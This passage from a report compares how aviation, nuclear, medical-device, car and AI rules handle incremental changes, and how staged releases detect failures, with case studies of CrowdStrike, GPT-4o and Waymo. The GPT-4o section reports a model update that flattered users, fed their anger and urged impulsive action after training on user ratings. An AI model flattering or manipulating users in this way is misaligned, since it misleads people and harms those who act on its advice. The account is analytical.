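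Lee and colleagues argue that safety cases for AI impose discipline on discussions of risk. Whoever writes one has to state their claims, comparisons and evidence, so others can find the weak point. This seems right even for an incomplete case. Thezvi calls the list in OpenAI's guidelines "miles ahead of where we are today" but does not think that carrying out every item would add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. A list of safeguards becomes an argument only if there is reason to believe that together they cover every serious way the system could cause harm. In the pharmacy's small case, that claim rested on two people's judgement, and it is much harder to support for a model with unfamiliar abilities.

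The comparison with aviation and nuclear power also offers limited reassurance, since the Nimrod case came from aviation. The team that wrote it had a known design, decades of records and an independent adviser. Lee and colleagues tried their own method on a government system that uses AI to evaluate tenders, which shows that people can apply it. A harder trial would have a team use such a method on a system whose hidden dangers are known to the organisers but not to the team, and count how many the team finds.

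## When the law requires a changed system to be approved again

The maintainers of an assurance case decide for themselves how much of it still holds after an upgrade. In regulated industries, however, a legal test determines which changes makers can carry out on their own judgement and which need a regulator's approval first. If the test requires approval only for large changes, a firm has a reason to make ten small changes instead of one large one.

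### Aircraft

The US aviation regulator, the FAA, approves an aircraft's design by issuing a type certificate, which lists the safety regulations the design meets. These regulations get stricter over the years, so for each change to an old design, someone has to decide whether the old regulations still apply.

Manufacturers changing an approved product could once, in most cases, comply with either the regulations named in its certificate or the current ones. An old text of this rule still appears in the FAA's *Designation of applicable regulations* (2022). The FAA replaced the rule in 2000. According to the notice of the new rule, *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products*, manufacturers were introducing fewer completely new designs and more products with multiple changes to approved designs. The FAA wrote in a 2013 document with the same title that small changes had "accumulated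 into significant differences from the original product".

The present rule, section 21.101 of the aviation regulations, reverses the default. The government's online edition, eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations*, requires the change and the areas it affects to meet the regulations in force when the manufacturer applies. Older regulations, going back no further than those in the certificate, are still enough in three cases:

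- The FAA finds that the change is not significant.
- The change does not affect the part in question.
- The change affects the part, but meeting the current regulation would add little safety or would be impractical.

These exceptions explain how the Boeing 737 MAX could be certified in 2017 partly on the basis of a 1967 certificate. Boeing did not have to bring parts unaffected by the new engines up to modern standards, and it also obtained an exception from part of the modern rule on crew alerts. In 2000 the FAA had required the "changed product" to comply with modern standards. *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2012) narrowed this requirement to the change and the areas it affected, so that the wording matched the FAA's practice.

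A reasonable argument for the narrower rule is that some manufacturers would keep old brakes if fitting better ones meant recertifying the whole aircraft. However, under eCFR's *Changes requiring a new type certificate*, a manufacturer must apply for a new certificate if a change is so large that it requires a substantially complete new investigation.

To prevent manufacturers from making a large change in small steps, the FAA considers each change together with all previous relevant design changes when deciding whether it is significant. A change is automatically significant if the assumptions used to certify the product no longer hold. Manufacturers also can't lock in old regulations by applying early, because an application for a large aircraft is valid for only five years. If a manufacturer applied in 2020 and won approval in 2028, it would have to meet regulations from 2023 or later.

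But someone has to notice when an assumption fails. Before the two 737 MAX crashes, the certification process did not detect that MCAS had invalidated Boeing's assumptions about pilots.

Congress responded to the crashes with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The act required the FAA to re-examine the assumptions behind amended certificates and to consider changes in the context of the whole aircraft. It also requires manufacturers of large aircraft to give the FAA details of any system that acts on the flight controls without a command from the crew, including how it can fail.

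Manufacturers now have to tell the FAA more, but as of August 2026 the legal test for keeping old regulations had not changed. Section 21.101 still had the same exceptions and the same definition of a significant change. Its only amendment since the crashes, in 2024, added fuel-efficiency standards.

### Reactors

US nuclear plant operators have more freedom. They describe their plant and its possible accidents in a safety analysis report, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews before it licenses the plant. Afterwards, section 50.59 of the nuclear regulations, given in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, lets them change the plant without asking, unless the change alters the technical specifications in the licence or the answer to any of eight questions is yes:

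1. Would an accident in the report become more than minimally more frequent?
2. Would equipment important to safety become more than minimally more likely to malfunction?
3. Would the consequences of an accident in the report become more than minimally worse?
4. Would the consequences of such a malfunction become more than minimally worse?
5. Could a type of accident happen that the report does not cover?
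6. Could equipment important to safety malfunction with a result that the report does not cover?
7. Would the change exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material?
8. Would it depart from the report's methods of calculation?

Suppose a plant has two cooling pumps with separate analogue controllers, and the operator replaces both with digital controllers that run the same program. If the new controllers are more reliable, the answer to the second question is no. But one software error could now stop both pumps at once. If the report considered only the loss of one pump, the answer to the sixth question is yes and the operator must apply for a licence amendment. Ariane 5 lost its main and backup guidance units to the same software error.

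The fifth and sixth questions cover new hazards, which a comparison of failure rates would miss. The regulation also applies to changes in procedures, including the "assumed operator actions and response times" in the report. An operator who gave staff less time to react to a fault would have to work through the questions even if the equipment stayed the same.

The operator answers the questions and keeps a written evaluation. The NRC receives a summary of each change at least every 24 months, so it may first hear of a change two years after the operator made it.

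Each new evaluation must account for earlier changes, including those the operator approved itself. This keeps the description of the plant up to date, but the operator then compares each change with the latest version of the plant instead of the one the NRC licensed. NEI 96-07, industry guidance that the NRC endorses, limits this effect for radiation doses by counting an increase as minimal only if it is no more than a tenth of the gap between the current dose and the regulatory limit.

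For example, if the limit is 25 units and the calculated dose from an accident is 5, the first change may add up to 2 units and the second up to 1.8. After ten such changes, the dose could be 25 − 20 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 18 units. The operator would never exceed the limit, but it could use up about two thirds of the safety margin without asking the NRC for approval.

The older test was stricter as written. Operators needed approval for any change that raised an "unreviewed safety question". In 1998 the staff proposed dropping that term and allowing minimal increases (NRC, 1999). The commission changed the rule in 1999 because operators had applied the old criteria inconsistently.

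In July 2026 the commission proposed to go further. NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would let operators answer the first two questions with a probabilistic risk assessment, a calculation that combines the chances of many separate failures into an overall frequency of serious accidents. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) gives the numerical limits:

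| Measure, per reactor per year | Largest increase from one change | Largest total |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to the reactor core | 5 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Large early release of radioactivity | 5 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 |

Numerical limits make the test easier to apply consistently, but they can still let many small increases in risk add up. Suppose a plant's frequency of core damage is 2 in 100,000 per year. It could make about 160 changes just under the first limit before it reached the limit on total frequency, and core damage would then be five times as likely. A limit on the total increase since the last outside review would prevent this. In practice the operator would also have to preserve its safety margins and defence in depth (several independent layers of protection).

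The committee generally supports the proposal but points out that the draft guidance contains little on how operators should judge those two conditions. It recommends that early NRC audits focus on them, but the NRC may be short of people to do the audits. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that an NRC commissioner told Congress in May that the agency had lost its most experienced staff.

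The proposal was not final when the committee wrote. The NRC's chairman expected the commission to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

### Medical devices

Most US medical devices that need clearance reach the market through the 510(k) route, named after a section of the law. The manufacturer has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. The new device must have the same intended use. Its technology may differ if the manufacturer shows that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate and that the differences raise no new kind of safety question. The evidence usually does not include a clinical trial.

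A predicate may itself have entered the market by comparison with an earlier device, and the chain can go back to devices on sale before the law of 1976. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013), by Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg in the New England Journal of Medicine, traces the ancestry of DePuy's ASR XL, an artificial hip in which a metal ball turns in a metal cup. That ancestry covers 95 devices over more than five decades, including 52 cups and 15 kinds of ball and sleeve.

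When the FDA cleared the ASR XL, it concentrated on three features: a porous surface that bone can grow into, metal moving against metal, and balls 57 to 63 mm across, larger than those of the predicates. No earlier device had combined all three. Evidence that each feature had a precedent, or differed little from one, could not show how the three would work together in a patient.

In 2010 the joint registry for England and Wales found that surgeons had to replace about 13% of these implants within five years, more than four times the rate for hip replacements in general, as Ardaugh and colleagues report. DePuy withdrew the device in Australia in 2009, citing declining demand, and recalled it worldwide in 2010.

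A chain of small differences can add up, as with the size of the ball in a hip implant. A study in The Lancet found that metal-on-metal hips fail at a rate about 2% higher for each extra millimetre of ball size, according to RAPS, the professional society for regulatory affairs. The effect of one extra millimetre would be very hard to detect in a comparison of two devices, but ten would raise the failure rate by about 22% (1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22).

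DePuy also had a related product, the ASR resurfacing implant. The FDA treated this implant as a new technique, so it asked for a clinical study, and the implant was never approved in the US. The two products faced very different demands for evidence because only one counted as a variation on earlier hips.

Leland Kim of the University of California, San Francisco, explains that a manufacturer can also use a voluntarily recalled device as a predicate, unless the FDA ordered it off the market or a court found that it was misbranded. The new device can then have the same known fault. In 2016 the FDA began to require full approval, with evidence of safety and effectiveness, for metal-on-metal total hip replacements.

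Tracing one failure doesn't show how often the 510(k) route fails. Hip implants that worked well probably have equally long chains of predicate devices, and nobody can tell from the length of the chain alone which devices are dangerous.

A manufacturer that changes its own device needs a new 510(k) clearance if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if the intended use changes in a major way. The manufacturer makes and documents this judgement. Under FDA guidance, manufacturers should compare the changed device with the version the FDA last cleared and consider all the changes since then together. Small changes therefore add up against a fixed baseline, unlike under the reactor rule.

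### Plans for future changes

Software that learns from data fits this system badly, because its makers may want to retrain it every few months. In December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The maker can then carry out the changes in the plan without a new submission. FDA guidance for AI devices, which the agency completed in December 2024, describes three parts:

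- **Description of modifications:** which changes the maker intends to make.
- **Modification protocol:** how it will develop, test and release them, and what results they must achieve.
- **Impact assessment:** what could go wrong, and how the protocol deals with that.

Suppose a company sells software that finds collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new makes of scanner if the new version finds at least 90% of collapsed lungs and does no worse on the old scanners. Teaching the software to also find pneumonia would fall outside this plan and need a new submission.

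Section 515C also prevents a chain like that of the hip implant, because only the version that the FDA cleared, before any changes under the plan, can serve as a predicate. A competitor cannot base its claim on a later retrained version, which the FDA has never reviewed.

### Cars

A carmaker can change the brake software of cars it has already sold by sending an update. In Europe, Japan and other places that apply the UN's vehicle regulations, a national authority approves each type of car before sale. UN Regulation 156 covers what happens to this approval when the software changes. In the US, carmakers instead certify their own vehicles.

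Under the regulation, the authority approves the carmaker's process for managing updates and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. For each update, the carmaker must determine and record whether it affects any approved system, whether it adds or alters functions, and whether the old test results still cover the car. If they do not, the carmaker must go back to the authority. If an update fails, the car must return to its previous software or enter a safe state.

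Software that is relevant to an approval can carry an identification number, which the carmaker must change when an update requires the approval to be extended or renewed. Inspectors can read the number from the car to identify this software. Customers of AI companies often still cannot confirm which version is answering them.

The carmaker decides whether an update affects an approved system, so if it decides wrongly, the authority may not hear of the update. Brakes, steering and other systems also have separate approvals, so an update to how a car recognises pedestrians might change how often and how hard the car brakes without affecting the brakes' approval.

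### AI systems in the EU and California

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Before selling such a system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the act's requirements. The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". As adopted in 2024, the act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

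When a system goes on learning in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not require a new assessment. This arrangement is similar to the FDA's plans but involves less outside scrutiny. Most providers of high-risk systems assess themselves, so often no regulator has approved the list of planned changes. Providers have a reason to describe these changes broadly, because "monthly retraining on new applications" would cover more than "retraining on up to 10,000 new applications, with error rates for men and women within one percentage point of each other".

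Under amendments that took effect in July 2026, these duties will begin on 2 December 2027 for systems in areas that the act lists, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. In general, a system already on sale when the duties begin comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. A provider can therefore avoid the assessment by leaving an older system unchanged, even if an upgrade would make it safer.

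Providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have had separate duties since August 2025. A company that modifies someone else's model can legally become the provider of the modified model. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, the indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training computation. Training computation is easy to measure but a poor guide to risk, since better scaffolding or a little fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour without using much of it.

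Developers of the most powerful models can show that they meet the act's safety duties by following the EU's code of practice. The code requires them to send the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, a report on each model's risks. They must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that its argument for accepting those risks no longer holds, for example because of further training, new tools or a serious incident. If the update is needed because the developer changed the model, the developer must finish the risk assessment before releasing the change.

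The code also calls for lighter evaluations between full assessments, to show when the next one is due. The developer defines the trigger points for them in advance, based on time, computation or new tools. These lighter evaluations can be automated and need not meet the code's standards for full evaluations.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a report when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, and the largest developers must include a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. The act does not define how large a modification must be to qualify, but the largest developers must explain in a published framework how they decide.

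The code and the Californian act both require developers to assess and report, but neither requires a regulator's permission to release a new version.

### The "similarly safe" rule

The code normally requires an updated report at least every six months on a developer's most capable models. A developer can skip it if, for each risk, the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. This is a no-worse-than claim in legal form, and it has three main conditions:

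1. The new model introduces no materially different ways for the risk to lead to harm.
2. Its scores on relevant benchmarks, which measure dangerous abilities, are no higher than the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin of error.
3. The developer knows of no difference between the models that could be expected to increase the risk.

Under this route, the reference model must have been through the full assessment itself or have been on the market before the code appeared. This rules out the long chains of comparisons that the 510(k) route allows. A developer cannot, for example, compare version 5 with version 4 if version 4 passed only by comparison with version 3. Like devices from before 1976 under 510(k), models that predate the code can serve as references without ever having had a full assessment.

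The second condition is weak when the benchmarks are too easy, because a model that is much better at hacking may then score no higher than the reference model. The third condition should then stop the developer from using the exception, but only if the developer has other evidence that the model is better at hacking.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework shows how one company applies these rules. Whenever OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it records its reasons along with "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". This is good practice because anyone planning an upgrade can check it against those conditions. If Ariane's engineers had recorded such conditions, they would have included "horizontal speed exceeds Ariane 4's range".

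The framework is vaguer about when a condition has failed. It says OpenAI will update a report "as appropriate" after a new risk assessment, but omits the code's rule that the update must come before a deliberate change goes on the market. Its rules for updating reports cover models under the EU act, and it gives no separate test for when a model is "substantially modified" in California. An outsider would therefore find it hard to use the framework to argue that a particular update needed a new report.

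### The tests side by side

| Law | What triggers a new review | Who judges this first | Evidence required | How small steps can get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US aircraft | Any design change, with stricter regulations for significant ones | Manufacturer proposes, FAA decides | Compliance for the change and affected areas | Nobody notices that an assumption has failed |
| US reactors | A yes to any of eight questions, or a change to the technical specifications | Operator | Application for a licence amendment | Baseline moves with each change |
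| US medical devices | Change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major new use | Manufacturer | Comparison with an earlier device | Chain of predicates from different makers |
| US devices with a change plan | Change outside the plan | Manufacturer | Tests that the plan sets out | Repeated attempts at the same test |
| Cars under UN rules | Update that affects an approved system | Carmaker, using an approved process | New evidence where old results no longer apply | Effects that cross between systems |
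| EU, high-risk AI | Unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new purpose | Provider | New conformity assessment, often by the provider | Broad description of planned changes |
| EU code, most powerful models | Risk argument no longer holds, or six months pass | Developer | Full risk assessment and updated report | "Similarly safe" result on easy tests |
| California, frontier AI | Substantially modified model | Developer | Published report | Developer sets the threshold |

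In every row except the first, the party that wants to make the change decides whether it needs a review. This saves regulators from reading about every new valve or bug fix. But a wrong decision can stay hidden until an audit or an accident, so the written reasons and the regulator's power to inspect them matter as much as the wording of the test.

### Judging each change or approving limits in advance

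Regulators can review each important change once the maker has designed it, as the FAA does, or they can agree in advance which changes the maker may carry out alone, as the FDA does with change control plans. Many laws combine the two approaches. The reactor rule, for instance, sets general limits in advance and requires NRC approval for any change beyond them.

Reviewing each change means that the evidence concerns the actual new version, and a reviewer can notice a hazard that nobody expected. If the pharmacy in the earlier examples had needed permission to open its AI service at night, a reviewer could have asked who would read the emergency messages, a question that no plan written for the daytime service would have included.

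The main drawback is delay. The FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) submission within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the manufacturer. At that pace, a company that updated its software every month would have three versions waiting at any time, and safety fixes would wait too. Corrected software for the Patriot crews at Dhahran arrived a day too late even without an outside review.

A slow review can also discourage improvement. The NRC argues that the eighth question has this effect, because operators may keep outdated methods of calculation when a better one requires a licence amendment. It therefore proposes letting operators with an approved programme for checking the credibility of their calculations change some methods without an amendment. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards describes this as approving the process instead of each model. The committee also notes that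 the proposal suits established suppliers with plenty of test data better than makers of new reactor designs, who have little operating experience.

When regulators approve limits in advance, the maker has to set its pass mark before it sees the results, so it can't explain away a bad result afterwards. The maker can also release a fix as soon as the fix passes.

But the pass mark protects patients only if the maker cannot keep trying. Suppose the X-ray company sets its test so that a version that finds exactly 90% of collapsed lungs has a 5% chance of passing. If the company trains and tests 14 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 51% (1 − 0.95¹⁴). A plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or raise the pass mark after each failure, and the company should keep a record of the versions that failed.

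Permitted changes can also interact, and the regulator may have reviewed each kind only on its own. A plan becomes outdated if the conditions of use change. If hospitals begin to use the X-ray software on children, a test on adults' images no longer covers all the software's patients, even if the company has followed the plan exactly.

Advance limits work well for repeated updates of the same kind, such as retraining on images from new scanners, because the maker can specify the test and the right answers beforehand. They work poorly for capability steps, because a plan written a year earlier could hardly list tests for abilities nobody had foreseen. For such steps, someone has to examine the new version itself, and neither the EU code nor California law always requires that person to be from outside the company.

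Expiry dates can help keep old approvals from lasting too long. The UN certificate for carmakers' update processes runs for three years, and the EU code expects new reports on the most capable models every six months. Both intervals are based on time rather than the number of changes, so a company that updates twice as often makes twice as many updates between reviews. Limiting the number of updates between reviews would avoid this, though companies might respond by putting more changes into each update.

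## What a staged release can and cannot reveal

Once a new version is approved, or if it needs no approval, a firm can use a staged release. It gives the version to a few users, watches for trouble and then adds more users in increments called exposure steps. Staging limits the harm a bad version can do and provides evidence that tests before release cannot, but some of the users who supply that evidence may be hurt.

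### From staff to everyone

Suppose the pharmacy chain's AI service answers 100,000 customers a day, and the chain wants to replace version 4 of the model with version 5. The release could have six steps:

1. Internal use: employees ask version 5 their own questions for a week or two, and pharmacists read the answers.
2. Canary release: the service picks 1% of customers at random and sends them to version 5. The name comes from the canaries that coal miners carried, because the birds reacted to poisonous gas before people did.
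3. Live comparison: the team compares these 1,000 customers a day with customers who get version 4 on the same days.
4. Waiting: the team keeps the share at 1% long enough for problems to appear and for customers to report them.
5. Widening: if the results are good enough, the share rises to 10%, then 50%, then 100%, with another comparison and another wait at each stage.
6. Rollback: if the results are bad, the service sends everyone back to version 4.

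The two groups have to use the service at the same time. If the team compared version 5 this week with version 4 last week, a flu outbreak could change customers' questions and make the new version look worse. Updating can also distort a comparison. Google found that sending out an update to an Android app could shift measurements of users' behaviour even when nothing in the app had changed. For some of its larger apps, it therefore sends the new version to one group and resends the old version to another as a placebo.

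The team also has to measure each stage separately. If version 5 tripled complaints among 1% of customers, complaints across the whole service would rise by only 2%, which nobody would notice. Sheehy and Reed advise engineers to write down before the release which results would stop it, such as a rise of 50 milliseconds in response time. Sanghi (2026) says in *Staged rollouts become safety evidence* that without such limits, the first week after a bad update turns into an argument about whether the problem is real or just noise. Sanghi, an engineer at the industrial vehicle company Cyngn, writes from experience and gives no figures. He also recommends practising the rollback, since some updates fail halfway and leave a vehicle's control units running different versions.

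### How many users it takes to see a rare failure

A canary release quickly reveals failures that are common. If version 5 gave 5% of customers a dangerous answer, about 50 of the first day's 1,000 customers would get one, instead of 5,000 after a full release. Rare failures take much longer to detect. If the two groups are of equal size, each needs about this many customers:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

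Here p₁ is the old failure rate and p₂ the new one. The number 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

Suppose version 4 gives a dangerous answer to 1 customer in 10,000 and version 5 to 2 in 10,000. Then:

n ≈ 7.85 × 0.0003 ÷ 0.0001² ≈ 235,000

If someone noticed every dangerous answer, the team would expect about 24 in the old group and 47 in the new one. Detecting a rise from 1 to 2 in 100 would take only about 2,300 customers in each group, while a rise from 1 to 2 in a million would take about 24 million.

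If far more customers stay on the old version, the team knows the old rate more precisely and needs fewer customers on the new one. For the chain's 100,000 customers a day, a version of the formula for unequal groups gives these figures:

| Share on version 5 | Customers needed on version 5 | Days | Extra customers who get a dangerous answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 100,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 10% | about 115,000 | 11 | 11 |
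| 50% | about 235,000 | 5 | 24 |

The smallest canary takes more than three months and still exposes about 10 extra customers to danger. If the chain instead gave version 5 to everyone at once and compared the results with its records, the test would take about one day and also produce about 10 extra dangerous answers. For a rare failure that people report immediately, staging hardly reduces the number of people harmed before the firm has enough evidence.

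Staging helps much more when reports are slow. If customers take a week to report a dangerous answer, a full release would cause about 70 more dangerous answers in that week, while a 1% canary would cause less than one. A live comparison is also more trustworthy than old records, for the same reason as in the flu example.

### Why daily checks raise false alarms

The formula assumes that the team looks at the results once, at the end. In practice, teams look every day so they can stop a dangerous release early. But the measured difference between two equally safe versions varies by chance, and each look is another opportunity to mistake that variation for a real difference. If the team tests at the 5% level after each tenth of the data and stops at the first significant result, the risk of a false alarm is about 19%. With 100 looks it is about 37%. Tracking many measurements at once raises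 the risk further.

One correction is to require stronger evidence at each look. With ten evenly spaced looks, a threshold of about 1% instead of 5% keeps the total risk of a false alarm at 5%. Another correction is a sequential test, which the team can check after every customer. The classic version, developed by the statistician Abraham Wald during the Second World War, keeps a running ratio of how well a doubled failure rate fits the data to how well an unchanged one does.

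The ratio starts at 1. Each dangerous answer doubles it, because such an answer is twice as likely if the rate has doubled. Each safe answer lowers it by about one part in 10,000, so about 6,900 safe answers halve it. The team rolls back when the ratio reaches 16 and widens the release when it falls to 0.21. These limits come from the risks that the team accepts, a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a doubled rate (0.8 ÷ 0.05 = 16 and 0.2 ÷ 0.95 = 0.21). The rule then looks like this:

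| Customers on version 5 so far | Widen if dangerous answers number at most | Roll back if they number at least |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Too early to widen | 6 |
| 20,000 | 0 | 7 |
| 50,000 | 4 | 12 |
| 100,000 | 12 | 19 |

The team keeps waiting while the result is between the two limits. On average, the test needs roughly 55,000 customers if the rate has doubled and 45,000 if it has not. A fixed-size test with the same risks would need about 85,000. Some runs need more than that, and the calculation assumes the team already knows the old rate well.

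When the possible harm is severe, the team should accept more false alarms, since an unnecessary pause usually does less harm than a missed danger. It should also require stronger evidence before widening the release. A team that checks daily and widens the release on the first day that looks fine can end up expanding a dangerous version, because even a dangerous version will have some days when no harm appears.

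### What the stages miss

Some failures are too rare for any canary release to catch. If a canary runs on 1% of traffic for a week without giving a dangerous answer, the 3/n rule implies only that the rate of dangerous answers is probably below about 4 in 10,000. After a full release, that could still mean more than 40 dangerous answers a day.

Waiting between stages also helps only if the wait is longer than the harm takes to appear. If version 5 recommends a dose that damages the liver after two months, a two-week canary release will not reveal the damage. A trial of Patriot batteries that crews restarted every few hours would not have revealed the timing error, however many batteries took part.

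The first users may also differ from the rest. Employees and volunteers tend to know a product well and forgive its faults. Google once found that searches in a dialect from a single Philippine island returned a blank page, and it delayed a major release to fix this. If 1 customer in 100,000 spoke such a dialect, a random canary group of 10,000 would have a 90% chance of including none. Vehicle fleets have the same problem with hardware configurations. Sanghi describes updates that work correctly but run more slowly on some configurations, causing dropouts that look random across the whole fleet.

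An attacker who discovers during the canary stage how to extract other customers' prescriptions from version 5 has a reason to wait until all customers are on it. The calculations above assume that the early failure rate resembles the later one, which may be false if attackers wait. For this kind of harm, the firm learns more by paying people to attack the system before release.

Rollback restores the old version, but it can't reverse harm the new one has already caused, such as a customer's illness from a wrong dose. If a company publishes a model's weights, anyone who has downloaded them can keep using that model after the company replaces it.

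Finally, a staged release doesn't protect users from changes that bypass it. Emergency fixes, settings changes, a supplier's unannounced model update and new instructions to an AI model may all reach everyone at once. Google warns against switching on a feature for all users in one step, even when its code was carefully released earlier.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike, a US security company, sells a sensor, a program that watches computers for attacks. On Windows, part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a memory error can crash the whole machine. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), new sensor code went first to the company's own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The company also sent out settings that told the sensor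 which new attack patterns to look for, but these updates did not go through the same stages.

The fault began with sensor code that CrowdStrike released in February 2024. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that one type of setting had 21 input fields, but the code supplied only 20 values. The mismatch was harmless as long as the settings accepted any value in the 21st field, because the program then did not read it. On 19 July, new settings required a particular value there, so the program read past the end of its list of values and crashed Windows.

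Several checks had passed before that:

| Check | Why it did not reveal the mismatch |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of the new code | All the test settings accepted any value in the 21st field |
| Stress test on 5 March | The test settings accepted any value |
| Four releases in March and April | None of them used the 21st field |
| Automatic validation on 19 July | The validator assumed that the code supplied 21 values |

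CrowdStrike cites the four successful releases as one of its reasons for going ahead with the fifth. But those four releases covered only settings that never used the faulty code. Microsoft had also certified the sensor, using the settings files that existed at the time.

CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then it had reached about 8.5 million machines, under 1% of all Windows computers, according to Microsoft's count, reported in *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft* (Doan and Day, 2024). Airlines grounded flights, hospitals cancelled operations and emergency call systems failed. Withdrawing the update protected machines that had not yet received it, but many that had received it could not restart properly, so at first people had to repair them by hand. About 99% of the sensors were working again by 29 July.

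The settings skipped the stages because they "had not previously been treated as code", as Adam Meyers, a CrowdStrike senior vice president, told Congress, according to The Record. Sheehy and Reed reject this distinction between settings and code. Speed mattered too, since the settings protect customers against attacks that are already happening. In the House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025), the record of that hearing, Meyers says the company sent out 10 to 12 such updates every day, each to all customers "in one session".

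A canary release would almost certainly have limited the damage, because the crash came soon after a machine received the file. Even if only 1 machine in 20 had crashed, a canary release to 100 machines would have had a 99% chance of producing at least one crash. Representative Eric Swalwell told the hearing that Symantec, another security firm, had started releasing updates in increments after a faulty update crashed customers' Windows machines in 2007.

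CrowdStrike has since changed its tests and its release process. It now checks the number of fields when it builds the sensor, tests each field with specific values and tests every new set of settings. The sensor also checks the length of the list before reading from it. New settings go first to a canary group and then to wider groups in turn, with a waiting period at each stage. According to *Testimony of Adam Meyers* (2024), the company also hired two outside firms to review its code and release process. According to CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025), sensors can now detect that a machine is crashing repeatedly and switch it to a safe mode, and customers can lock their machines to one version of the settings.

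This is the company's own account of its repairs. Meyers acknowledged at the hearing that, under the new process, customers who choose to delay updates go without the latest information about attacks while they wait.

### GPT-4o, April 2025

Unlike CrowdStrike's update, which skipped the live stages, OpenAI's GPT-4o update went through a live comparison and appeared to do well. OpenAI began releasing it in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of two post-mortems, OpenAI announced the rollback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

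The second post-mortem, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the evidence that the company had before the release:

- Its standard tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good.
- In a live comparison, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers thought that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.
- OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

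OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the training signal that limited flattery.

The live comparison also relied on what users liked. People often like flattery, so the fault could raise the score that was supposed to reveal it. A larger sample would not have helped, because it would only have measured users' approval more precisely. The team needed a measurement that flattery would not improve, such as how often the model agrees with plainly false statements.

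The release also left little time to observe the new version before it reached everyone, which took about a day. OpenAI did most of its monitoring over the following weekend. The problem was clear by Sunday, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The rollback restored the earlier model but could not undo the effects on people who had already acted on bad advice.

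OpenAI then changed its launch rules. It promised to treat problems such as deception, hallucination and personality as reasons to block a release, even when live comparisons look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add tests for sycophancy, announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations, and sometimes let volunteers try a release early. Its cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, over concerns about honesty and asking permission, fits the first promise.

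### Waymo and closed freeways, 2026

An operator can also stage a release by place and operating conditions. In 2026, Waymo did something like a rollback of this kind when it took its driverless taxis off freeways but kept them in service elsewhere.

CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that some Waymo cars drove past signs saying the ramp was closed and into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving in May, and in June it filed a recall, which for a driverless fleet means a software correction. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) lists 3,871 recalled cars and at least 13 incidents, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco.

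In November, California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from the state's freeways. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the department said that three cars had entered restricted construction zones near Burlingame and another had tried to pass a police car that was slowing traffic. Waymo then filed two more recalls. It said that nobody had reported a collision or injury involving the closed lanes and that it was still working on a remedy. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, counts 11 entries into closed lanes. The size of the November recall is uncertain, because Hale's title gives 4,488 cars while The Machine Record cites a report of 3,871, which is the June figure. It is also unclear whether the cars near Burlingame had received any correction after June.

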